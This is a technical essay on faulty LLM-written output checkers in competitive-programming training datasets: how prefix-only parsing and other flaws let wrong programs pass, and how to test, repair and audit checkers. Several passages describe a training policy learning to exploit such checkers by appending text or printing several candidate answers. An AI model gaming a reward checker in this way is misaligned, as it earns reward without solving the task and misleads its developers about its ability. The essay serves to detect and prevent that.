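*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* excluded every problem that needs a special judge from its benchmark, TestCase-Eval. One such problem gives a list of sticks and asks for any four that form an isosceles trapezoid. The paper then ran ten correct human-written programs on each remaining problem and kept the problem only if all ten printed the same output for the same input.

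The second step catches problems that allow several answers without saying so clearly. It can miss some, since ten programmers might all scan the input from left to right and find the same one of several valid answers. But a problem that passes both steps can normally use a standard token comparison, which rejects trailing output.

### Testlib checkers in CodeContests+

The other option is to have a language model write the missing checkers. In CodeContests+, an agent picks a ready-made checker for problems with one right answer and writes a custom one, in C++ with testlib, for problems with several. The system then runs the checker on the example in the problem statement, using the sample output as both the contestant's output and the reference answer. If the checker rejects the sample output, the agent receives the error and revises the code.

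This test can reveal only false rejects. A checker that accepted everything would pass it.

Testlib makes this weak test more useful because it rejects any output that a checker leaves unread. If the agent writes a checker that doesn't read the second half of an answer, the checker rejects the sample output and the agent has to fix the checker. A Python checker with the same omission would accept the sample, so the test would miss the mistake.

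Wang and colleagues published one of these checkers in full, for Codeforces problem 152E. The input describes a garden of n by m squares, the number of flowers on each, and a few important squares. The program must cover squares with concrete so that the important ones are covered and connected, while killing as few flowers as possible. It prints the number of flowers killed, then a plan of the garden in n rows.

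The checker reads one integer and n tokens, and requires each token to have m characters. It takes n and m from the input file, so the contestant can't influence how much it reads. It finishes with `quitf(_ok)` and has no separate end-of-file check, which is correct in standard testlib because `quitf(_ok)` checks for trailing output automatically. However, Wang and colleagues adapted testlib to make it easier for language models to use, and they don't say whether their version kept the automatic check. The checker rejects an extra row or a final "done" if the check was kept, and is prefix-only otherwise.

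The same checker also compares the contestant's total with the reference total too early, before it tests whether the plan connects the important squares. A program that prints 0 and a plan with no concrete appears to beat the reference answer, so the checker returns Fail, the verdict for a mistake by the organisers. This does no harm if the training system counts Fail as a rejection, but a system that skipped the test as broken would accept the program.

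### Python checkers and a second model pass

*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 27,965 problems whose checkers are Python scripts. In the first prompt, a model reads the problem and decides whether it needs a custom checker. If so, the model fills in a function, `is_valid_output`, that takes the input, the output and the reference answer and returns true or false. In a second prompt, a model reviews the finished script for logical errors and rewrites the code if it finds any.

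No library checks for leftover output here, so the model has to write that check itself. Neither prompt mentions trailing output. The second one does tell the reviewer that the script should return false for illegal output, which covers the case if the reviewer thinks of it. For the problem of printing any prime factor of n, the framework would permit this function:

```python
def is_valid_output(input_str, output_str, reference_output_str):
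    n = int(input_str)
    p = int(output_str.split()[0])
    return is_prime(p) and n % p == 0
```

The checker accepts every right answer, but it parses only the beginning of the output. Writing `int(output_str)` instead would fix this, since Python ignores whitespace around a number but raises an error if other text follows.

As written, the framework's script also can't run on some large inputs, because it receives all three texts as command-line arguments and Linux normally limits a single argument to 128 kilobytes. Contest inputs with 200,000 numbers are often larger than that.

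Fu and colleagues measured the effect of the second pass on 700 special-judge problems from Open-R1, an open project that publishes a Codeforces dataset. They generated 100 test cases per problem and called a checker valid if it passed more than 95 of them. The first pass produced 334 valid checkers, and the second raised the number to 426. They report this as a 27.5% improvement, which is the relative gain. The share of problems with a valid checker rose from 48% to 61%, leaving 274 without one.

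Fu and colleagues don't say whether the 100 cases include wrong outputs. If the cases contain only correct ones, a checker that accepts everything would count as valid, and the 426 would include an unknown number of lenient checkers. According to the paper, the repairs mostly added stricter validity checks and more reasonable error tolerances. Stricter checks alone can't make a checker accept more correct outputs, so either the cases include some wrong outputs, or the gain came from the better tolerances and from fixing scripts that crashed.

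These numbers cover only the checkers that Fu and colleagues generated, not any that Open-R1 supplies. A Codeforces dataset on Hugging Face, apparently of the same kind, has a `generated_checker` column next to the official tests. The programs in that column range from 363 to about 9,750 characters long. Users have to read or run a program to find out whether it reads to the end of the output.

### Comparing two outputs

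*HARDTESTGEN* (2025), the pipeline behind the HardTests dataset, prompts the model for a slightly different function, which takes the test input and two outputs and returns whether the outputs are equivalent. The pipeline found that 25.4% of its problems need such a function, close to the quarter that Wang and colleagues estimated for Codeforces. HardTests has 47,136 problems by Fu and colleagues' count, so that is about 12,000 functions. Writing the tests and any judging function cost an average of $0.23 per problem.

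The model again has to write the end-of-file check, and the request for equivalence may make it easier to forget. A natural way to write the function is to parse both outputs with the same code and compare the results. If that code reads only the first value, both "13 done" and "7" are read as valid prime factors of 91, and the function reports them as equivalent.

The pipeline also runs up to eight correct human programs on every input and keeps only the tests on which they agree. This is a good way to find invalid inputs, but it can't expose a checking function that reads only the start of the output, because correct programs don't print anything after the answer.

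*ScaleBox* splits the work between two prompts. The first has the model identify problems with several valid outputs or a numerical tolerance, and give a confidence score so that the builders can filter out doubtful cases. The second includes an example judge and has the model write a Python program that reads the input, output and answer from three files and reports its verdict through the exit code. The model is likely to copy the example's structure, so if the example tests for leftover tokens, many of the generated judges probably will too.

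### Three candidates and 40 cases

In *AutoCode*, a language model first produces 40 test cases, each with a valid input, a plausible output that may contain mistakes, the reference program's output and the expected verdict. The model then writes three candidate checkers, and the system keeps the one that gives the expected verdict most often.

This is a better test than a sample output because it includes wrong answers. But it catches unread trailing output only if the model includes some in the 40 cases, and even then the fault lowers a candidate's score only slightly. If one case has an extra token, a prefix-only checker can still score 39 out of 40 and beat a candidate that reads everything but gets two other cases wrong. The three candidates come from the same model, so they may well share the fault. *AutoCode* doesn't say whether the candidates use testlib.

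For interactive problems, *AutoCode* makes small logical changes to the reference program, such as replacing < with ≤, and selects the interactor that rejects the most altered programs while accepting the original. None of the changes it lists adds text after the final answer, and Testlib doesn't check for such text in interactors, so a generated interactor could easily accept it.

Selecting checkers had little measurable effect. In a test on 720 recent Codeforces problems, the full system wrongly rejected 1.2% of correct programs. The rate was 1.3% without the selection tests for input validators and 1.4% without those for checkers. The margin of error was 0.3 percentage points, so these differences could be due to chance. *AutoCode* suggests that selection mainly helps weaker models.

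The table compares the five pipelines on the question of leftover output.

| Source | Form of a custom checker | How the builders test it | What has to catch trailing output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | C++ with testlib | Sample output | Testlib, if the adapted version still does |
| Klear-CodeTest | Python function | Review by a model | The generated code |
| *HARDTESTGEN* | Python function comparing two outputs | No separate test described | The generated code |
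| *ScaleBox* | Python program | No separate test described | The generated code |
| *AutoCode* | Not specified | 40 generated cases | Depends on the library |

### Attacking a checker and rewriting it

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, tested checkers much more aggressively. Their system mainly generates inputs that break wrong programs, but it first calibrates the input validator and the checker for each problem. The calibration of a checker is a loop:

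1. A language model reads the problem statement and the checker's code, and looks for missing tests or comparisons that are too rigid.
2. It proposes an input with two outputs, a wrong one that the checker may accept and a right one that it may reject.
3. The system runs the checker on both.
4. If either attack succeeds, the system adds the case to the prompt and has the model write the checker again. If both fail, it counts a failed attempt.
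5. The loop ends after a fixed number of failed attempts in a row.

If a supposedly right output is actually wrong, the repair would damage a sound checker. To reduce this risk, Shi and colleagues use only small inputs, make the model derive the answer step by step, and have a second model audit the result. Human experts wrote or patched the tools in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for hard problems. People also reviewed every checker that the calibration had changed, so the results reflect a good deal of human checking.

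The attack prompt leaves a gap in testing for trailing output because it instructs the model to make sure its output strictly follows the required format. The typical attack is therefore a well-formed answer with a wrong value. A model that follows the prompt won't try an output such as "7 done", which breaks the format.

### A published repair

However, the one checker repair that Shi and colleagues print in full concerns format. In Codeforces problem 25B, a program must split a string of digits into groups of two or three, separated by hyphens. The CodeContests+ checker reads the first line of the output, deletes the spaces, splits the line at the hyphens and tests each group. The C++ function it uses to split the line returns no empty group after a final hyphen, so the checker does not detect that hyphen.

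The repaired checker examines every character in the line, rejects any whitespace, and splits the text with its own loop. The two checkers behave as follows for the input 1234, assuming that testlib's automatic check works. Bold marks a wrong verdict.

| Output | Does the problem allow it? | Original checker | Repaired checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-34 | Yes | accept | accept |
| 12-34- | No | **accept** | reject |
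| 12 -34 | No | **accept** | reject |
| 12-34, then "done" on a new line | No | reject | reject |
| 12-34, then a space | Yes, under the usual rule on whitespace | accept | **reject** |

The final hyphen in "12-34-" is trailing output. Testlib can't catch it because the checker has already read the whole line. The mistake is easy to make, since a loop that prints a hyphen after every group produces it. A model that writes such a loop would get full reward from the original checker.

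The repair removes both false accepts but adds a false reject, because a correct program that prints a space at the end of the line now fails. Reading the answer with `readToken` instead of `readLine` would have avoided this.

### How much the repairs changed

Shi and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 CodeContests+ problems with custom checkers, using submissions already labelled correct or incorrect. They added the repairs one at a time:

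| Setup | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ as published | 82.18% | 95.34% |
| With repaired input validators | 82.08% | 95.50% |
| With repaired checkers as well | 84.04% | 96.62% |
| With added tests as well | 96.05% | 96.38% |

The repaired validators slightly lowered the first figure because they removed invalid inputs, some of which had made wrong programs fail by accident.

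Repairing the checkers reduced the share of wrong programs accepted from 17.92% to 15.96%, or by about a ninth. The share of correct programs rejected fell from 4.50% to 3.38%, or by a quarter. The added tests then removed three quarters of the remaining false accepts. On these problems, weak tests caused many more false accepts than faulty checkers did.

The last step also lowered the acceptance rate for correct programs by 0.24 points. Shi and colleagues attribute this to hidden bugs in programs that had passed the original tests. This is plausible because experts examined a random sample of 600 added cases and found them all valid.

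The results give the effect on programs but not the number of checkers that changed, so the improvement could come from fixing small faults in many checkers or serious faults in a few. Faults shared by many checkers would be the greater concern for training.

### Too strict or too lenient

Wang and colleagues found that their agent's errors were concentrated in problems with several valid answers, and that its checkers rejected right answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. Fu and colleagues' account of Klear-CodeTest suggests the opposite pattern, since their repairs mainly made checkers stricter and reduced false accepts.

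Part of the difference may come from the tools. If a testlib checker leaves part of an answer unread, the library rejects the answer, whereas a plain Python function with the same omission accepts it. The way the builders looked for errors may also have contributed. Running a checker on a sample output finds only false rejects, while a reviewer reading the code can also notice missing checks. Neither paper counts the two kinds of error in its checkers, so these explanations are guesses.

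*AutoCode* compared judging setups, each consisting of tests and checkers, on 7,538 problems and 195,988 human submissions. TACO, which appears in the table, is a training set with test inputs written by a language model.

| Dataset | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% |
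| *AutoCode* | 3.7% | 14.1% |

Every dataset rejected correct programs more often than it accepted wrong ones. But an invalid input or a tight time limit can also make a correct program fail, so the table doesn't show that the checkers are too strict.

The figure for CodeContests+ is also hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' finding that the published version rejected under 5% of correct programs on problems with custom checkers. Their repairs to the validators and checkers changed that figure by little more than a percentage point, so the repairs can't explain the gap. The two evaluations used different samples of problems, and Shi and colleagues reproduced the Codeforces compilers and settings. Until somebody explains the difference, an error rate from one of these studies doesn't reliably predict what another team will get from the same dataset.

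### Why human submissions reveal little about trailing output

None of these studies isolates trailing output. Most of them use programs that people submitted to real contests. Those people had no reason to print anything after the answer, because the official judge would normally have rejected the submission. A wrong human submission usually has a wrong algorithm and prints a wrong answer in the right format.

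The comparison of false-accept rates in the *AutoCode* table might not reveal prefix-only parsing even if every checker had this fault. Suppose that one in 1,000 wrong submissions prints the right answer and then a forgotten debugging message. Using only prefix-only checkers would then raise a dataset's false-accept rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is no larger than the table's margin of error of 0.1 to 0.2 points.

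Two of the evaluations used programs written by language models. *AutoCode* ran 33 such programs on each of its 720 recent problems and wrongly accepted 1.3% of the incorrect ones. Fu and colleagues sampled programs from three DeepSeek models, but they labelled a program correct if it passed a collection of test suites that included their own. If a faulty checker accepted a wrong program on every test, it would be labelled correct and the error would not appear in the results. The models in both evaluations had not been trained against the checkers under test, so they had no chance to learn what those checkers overlook.

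The most important number for training is the share of checkers that accept a correct answer followed by extra text. By the earlier calculation, printing extra text increases the average reward only if this share exceeds the share of programs that pass. No dataset here reports it, although it can be measured by adding text to correct outputs, without any submissions.

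## How to test and repair a checker

A tester can find out whether a checker ignores extra text by adding some to one accepted output per problem and seeing whether the checker still accepts it. Similar changes expose most of the other faults described so far, and none of these tests require reading the checker's code.

### Changing an accepted output

For one test input, the procedure is:

1. Run a trusted solution and give its output to the checker. If the checker rejects it, fix that first.
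2. Make changed copies of the output:
   - add a word to the end of the last line;
   - add one more value of the same kind as the answer;
   - add a line of text;
   - add a second full answer that differs from the first;
   - put a wrong answer before the right one;
   - print the whole output twice;
   - remove the last token;
   - remove everything.
3. Discard any copy that the problem allows.
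4. Run the checker on the rest. It should give an ordinary rejection every time. Full or partial credit is a false accept, and a crash is a bug even if the judging system happens to count it as a rejection.
5. Return to the original output and change only the whitespace. The checker should accept every version unless the layout is part of the answer.

*Pisek* (Mareš and Skýpala, 2025) lists irregularities that turn up in real text files, including spaces at the end of a line, several spaces in a row, tabs, unusual newline characters, a missing final newline and extra blank lines at the end of the file. This list works well for step 5.

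It's worth repeating the procedure on several inputs. If the problem has a special answer such as −1 for "no solution", one of the inputs should have that answer, because checkers often accept that answer at a separate point in the code.

The table shows how nine faulty checkers from earlier sections respond to five of the changed copies for n = 91, where the correct output is 7. A slash marks a line break, and bold marks a false accept.

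| Faulty checker | 7 done | 7 / done | 13 / 7 | 7 / 7 | (nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | **accept** | **accept** | reject | **accept** | crash |
| First line | reject | **accept** | reject | **accept** | reject |
| Pairs from `zip` | **accept** | **accept** | reject | **accept** | **accept** |
| Any token | **accept** | **accept** | **accept** | **accept** | reject |
| Last token | reject | reject | **accept** | **accept** | crash |
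| Equal sets | reject | reject | reject | **accept** | reject |
| Letters deleted before comparing | **accept** | **accept** | reject | reject | reject |
| testlib, `stoi` on the first line | **accept** | reject | reject | reject | crash |
| testlib, loop until the output ends | Fail | Fail | reject | Fail | **accept** |

Printing the answer twice exposes six of the nine. Adding a word on the same line and emptying the output expose the other three, so someone short on time could start with these three changes.

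Tests that add only non-integer text after the right output would miss the fault in Pisek's two example judges, which never check how many integers the program printed. If the right output is "2 3", both judges reject "2 3 done" but give half points to "2 3 5", so only a test with an extra integer exposes the fault.

The wrong answer in the list must be one that the task doesn't accept. If the task is to print any prime factor of 91, then 7 and 13 are both correct, so the tester should put a 4 in front instead. The checker must still reject "7 13", because the task asks for one number.

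For a training set, the tester should report the share of faulty checkers separately for each change. A policy that leaves debugging text after its answer exploits different checkers from one that prints several candidates, and a combined figure would not show this difference.

### When a longer output can also be right

Step 3 takes more thought if the length of the answer can vary. Suppose the task is to print one or more distinct prime factors of n, in any order. For n = 30, both "2 3" and "2 3 5" are correct. A test script that requires a rejection whenever it adds a number would wrongly report a false accept in a sound checker.

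The answer format matters a lot here. The table compares a plain list with one where the program first prints how many factors follow.

| Change | Plain list, from "2 3" | Count first, from "2 / 2 3" |
|---|---|---|
| Add the factor 5 | right | wrong |
| Add 7, which doesn't divide 30 | wrong | wrong |
| Add "done" | wrong | wrong |
| Remove the last token | right | wrong |
| Print everything twice | wrong, because factors repeat | wrong |
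| Remove everything | wrong | wrong |

When the output includes the count, every change in the table makes the output wrong, so a script can test the checker without problem-specific logic. The script should also update the count and the list together, because the checker must accept "3 / 2 3 5".

For the plain list, the tester can add only text that no right answer could contain, such as a word, or a number that doesn't divide n. The tester can also compute every right answer for a small input by brute force. For n = 30 there are only seven possible sets of factors, and the script can look up each changed output among them to find the expected verdict.

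### What contest tools test automatically

Pisek includes a simple version of this procedure. If a problem has a custom judge, Pisek runs it on randomly changed copies of correct outputs, a technique known as fuzzing. According to its *Config v3 documentation*, it makes 250 copies by default. It cuts off a tenth of the copies in the middle, empties one line in another tenth, and swaps one token for another in the remaining four fifths. An author can change the number of copies with the `fuzzing_thoroughness` setting, or set it to 0 to turn the test off.

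This test looks only for crashes, which is sensible for random changes because a changed output may also be correct, while a crash on any output is a bug. Mareš and Skýpala report that fuzzing often crashes judges that parse output sloppily, but they give no counts. They also want a more powerful fuzzer and a shared parsing library, because judge authors keep rewriting parsing code without taking enough care over malformed text.

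Pisek's `judge_rejects_trailing_string` setting adds a string to the end of correct outputs and requires the judge to reject them. Pisek's three random changes don't cover this case, because none of them adds anything to the end of the output. The setting is on by default, so a Pisek user who writes a prefix-only judge should discover the flaw before the contest.

The Kattis format takes a different approach and lets authors save wrong outputs with the problem, in a directory named `invalid_output`. Each case has three files, which for the running example might be:

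| File | Content | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| `extra-word.in` | 91 | the input validators accept it |
| `extra-word.ans` | 7 | the output validator accepts it as an output |
| `extra-word.out` | 7 done | the output validator rejects it |

A validator that rejects everything fails the test because of the middle requirement. That requirement also makes these cases stricter than ordinary ones, where the answer file may hold any information the validator needs and doesn't have to be a valid output.

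A test script should require exit code 43, the format's code for a wrong answer, so that a crash doesn't count as a rejection.

The 2023-07 draft introduced these directories. Kattis' *Changelog* (2025) lists support for invalid test data under version 2025-09, and ICPC's *Problem Package Format Specification* described the draft as not yet widely supported, so older packages won't contain such cases. The newer layout also has a `valid_output` directory, shown in a diagram in *Managing Code Evolution* (Andersson, Gilabert and colleagues, 2025). Judging by its name, it would suit the copies that differ only in whitespace.

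Andersson and colleagues worked on problemtools, Kattis' software for checking problem packages. They write that its `verifyproblem` program warns the problem author if an output validator accepts junk. This is a weak test for trailing output, because a checker that reads one integer and stops will reject most junk at the first token.

Another tool for preparing contests, BAPCtools, can run the saved invalid cases with the command `bt validate --invalid`. Its `bt fuzz` command tests the accepted solutions on random inputs but doesn't change their outputs.

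Saved cases and random changes complement each other. A tool can make random changes without any work from the author, but it usually can't determine which verdict is right. Someone has to write the saved cases, but they include the right verdict and can be rerun after every later edit to the checker.

### A checker that accepted backticks for ten years

A checker can also overlook invalid characters. In November 2024, Codeforces user 035966_L3 (2024) reported a fault in the checker for Digraphs, a problem in the site's "gym" of past contests, in *Weird checker on 100299K*. The input lists pairs of letters, and the task is apparently to fill a grid with letters so that no listed pair appears in it. One case listed all 676 possible pairs. The user's program printed a backtick, which isn't a letter, and the checker accepted it.

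The user then submitted a program that never reads the pairs and prints a 20-by-20 grid of backticks for every case, and it passed the whole problem. The user estimated that the fault had existed for 10 or 11 years. An edit to the post in April 2025 added the question of why nobody had fixed it.

The backtick comes immediately before "a" in ASCII, so the first one was probably an off-by-one error. A correct program never prints a backtick, which may be why the fault lasted so long. A model in training would need only one lucky sample to find a program that earns full reward without solving the problem.

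None of the changes in step 2 would have found this fault, because the grid has an acceptable size and nothing follows it. Replacing a token with characters that the problem forbids would have found it, so that change belongs on the list too. Pisek's fuzzer swaps tokens, but it would have missed the fault because the checker didn't crash.

### Repair code in Python and C++

The repair for a prefix-only checker is to read the answer, check the count, and then require that only whitespace remains. The examples below judge the version of the prime-factor problem with a count, for n up to 10⁹. In Python:

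```python
def check(input_text, output_text):
    n = int(input_text)
    tokens = output_text.split()
    if not all(re.fullmatch("[0-9]{1,9}", t) for t in tokens):
        return False
    numbers = [int(t) for t in tokens]
    if not numbers or numbers[0] < 1:
        return False
    k, items = numbers[0], numbers[1:]
    return (len(items) == k
            and len(set(items)) == k
            and all(p > 1 and n % p == 0 and is_prime(p) for p in items))
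```

`split` reads the whole output, so comparing `len(items)` with k catches both missing and extra values without a separate end-of-file check. The pattern is there because Python's `int` function accepts loosely formatted numbers such as "1_3", which it reads as 13.

In C++, with the stream names from the Kattis helper file, a small function reads one token and converts it:

```cpp
int read_int() {
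    std::string t;
    if (!(author_out >> t)) wrong_answer("output ends too soon");
    if (t.size() > 9 || t.find_first_not_of("0123456789") != std::string::npos)
        wrong_answer("not a whole number");
    return std::stoi(t);
}
```

The main part of the checker is then:

```cpp
int n;
judge_in >> n;
int k = read_int();
if (k < 1) wrong_answer("at least one factor required");
std::set<int> seen;
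for (int i = 0; i < k; i++) {
    int p = read_int();
    if (p < 2 || n % p != 0 || !is_prime(p)) wrong_answer("not a prime factor");
    if (!seen.insert(p).second) wrong_answer("repeated factor");
}
std::string extra;
if (author_out >> extra) wrong_answer("trailing output");
accept();
```

Reading p directly with `author_out >> p` would be shorter, but the checker would then accept "2+3" as 2 and then 3, because a C++ stream doesn't need a space between two integers. In testlib, `readInt` replaces the helper function and `quitf(_ok)` replaces the last test.

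After a repair, the tester should run the whole procedure again, including the whitespace versions. Step 5 would have caught the false reject that the CodeHacker repair introduced.

### Interactors and marked answers

An interactor has no finished output to change, so the tester has to change the program. For the number-guessing problem, the tester could write versions of a correct program that print "done" after the right guess, make another guess after it, or stop before finding the number. The interactor should reject all of them if the problem statement forbids further output.

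The Kattis format allows `invalid_output` cases only for non-interactive problems. The altered guessing programs can instead go in `submissions/wrong_answer`, which holds example programs that the judge must reject.

The interactor can usually close its own output before it looks for text after the final guess, which keeps it and the program from waiting for each other. A program waiting for another reply then reaches the end of its input and can stop.

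Mareš and Skýpala describe further problems with interactive judges for CMS, a contest management system that Pisek supports. The interface can't report a wrong answer differently from a protocol violation, so a tester can't be sure what caused a rejection. Pisek converts unusual newlines and text encodings before an ordinary judge reads the output, but not for interactive problems, so their judges have to handle the raw text.

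Some harnesses, by contrast, let a program print whatever it likes as long as it marks its final answer. Suppose the prompt asks for the text `ANSWER:` before the answer. A sound rule is:

```python
parts = output.split("ANSWER:")
accept = len(parts) == 2 and check(input_text, parts[1])
```

Everything before the marker is free text, and the strict checker checks everything after it. An output with no marker or two markers fails because splitting it at the marker gives one or three parts instead of two. Rejecting two markers prevents a program from submitting two candidate answers. Accepting the first or last marked answer would reintroduce the prefix-only or last-token rule.

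The test procedure then applies to the text after the marker, with two extra cases. The harness must reject an output with two marked answers and accept an output with debugging text before the marker. However, programs written for this harness fail on an ordinary contest judge, because the marker is extra text.

### Judging old outputs again

After repairing a checker, a developer needs to find out how many past rewards were wrong. Pisek shows how to do this with little computation. It stores the results of each step, so when an author changes the judge, it can judge the stored outputs again without rerunning the solutions. It also stores a cryptographic hash of the data each result depended on, including file contents and settings, and repeats the step if the hash no longer matches.

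For each test, a training system could log the full output, the verdict, and a hash of the checker's code and options. If a version of the checker turns out to be faulty, developers can use the hash to find every reward it gave. The system should not truncate long outputs in the log, because that would remove the trailing output first.

An end-of-file check can only turn acceptances into rejections, so an audit of that repair needs only the outputs of rewarded programs, which limits the storage needed. A repair that also fixes false rejects is harder to audit. Many systems stop at the first failed test, so the program has to be rerun to get its outputs for the remaining tests. Programs also have to be rerun if the system didn't store their outputs. The new results can differ slightly for programs that use random numbers or run close to the time limit.

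With the outputs at hand, the audit has five steps:

1. Judge a sample with the old checker and confirm that it gives the recorded verdicts.
2. Judge all the outputs with the repaired checker.
3. Recompute the reward of each program from its new verdicts.
4. Count the rewards that changed, by problem and by training step.
5. Read some of the outputs behind the changes.

If rᵢ is the old reward of program i and r′ᵢ the new one, the share of undeserved rewards is

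$$\frac{\#\{i : r_i = 1 \text{ and } r'_i = 0\}}{\#\{i : r_i = 1\}}$$

Step 4 counts by training step because an average over the whole run doesn't show whether the rate changed. Suppose the average is 3%. If the rate stayed near 3% throughout, the model was probably printing the same stray text that it printed before training. If it rose from 0.1% to 10%, the model probably learned to exploit the fault.

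Each undeserved reward also lowered the advantage of the correct programs in its GRPO group, so the effect on training extends beyond the programs counted here.

Reading the outputs in step 5 guards against errors in the repair itself. Andersson and colleagues made a similar comparison when they restructured existing code for Kattis. They ran the old and new versions on a large collection of old problem packages and treated any difference as a sign of a mistake. A checker repair is meant to change some results, so a person has to decide which differences are corrections and which are new faults.

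An audit can't show what the model would have learned from the right rewards, because the model would have written different programs. Finding out takes a new training run, perhaps from a checkpoint saved before the undeserved rewards became common.

### Correct programs that leave debugging text

A strict checker gives no credit to programs that solve the problem but also print an extra line such as "checked 12 candidates". There seem to be no published figures on how often model-written programs do this, so a developer would have to measure it.

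On easy problems, penalizing extra output does little harm and some good. Suppose a group of eight contains four correct programs with clean output, one correct program that also prints debugging text, and three wrong ones. A strict checker gives each clean program an advantage of +1 and the untidy one −1, so the model learns to leave the text out. On a hard problem, the untidy program may be the only correct one in its group, and the model then learns nothing from it under a strict checker.

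The easiest remedy is to say in the prompt that the program must print only the answer. The model then doesn't have to learn this rule from failed programs, and the checker stays just as strict. This won't help if the model doesn't follow the instruction, but training against a strict checker should correct that on problems the model can already solve.

The prompt can also tell the model to send debugging text to standard error, a second output stream that the checker doesn't read. In Python this means adding `file=sys.stderr` to a print statement, and in C++ it means writing to `cerr`. Programs can then keep their debugging text and still pass. The harness has to keep the two streams separate, because otherwise a warning from the Python interpreter can make a correct program fail. It must also keep reading the error stream or discard it, since a program that fills an unread pipe, which usually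 holds 64 kilobytes on Linux, stalls until it times out.

The checker needs a distinct code for "right answer, then extra text", much like the format error that testlib returns for leftover output. Logging this fault separately lets the developer track how common it is, and on which problems, while still giving these programs no reward. The log also shows when a policy has started to print several candidate answers, because the extra text will consist of answers instead of messages.

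All three measures work together, and none requires a lenient checker. If the log still contains many hard problems whose only correct programs fail because of extra text, requiring a marked final answer is better than ignoring the text. Programs can then print any amount of debugging output before the marker, and the checker still accepts only one answer.
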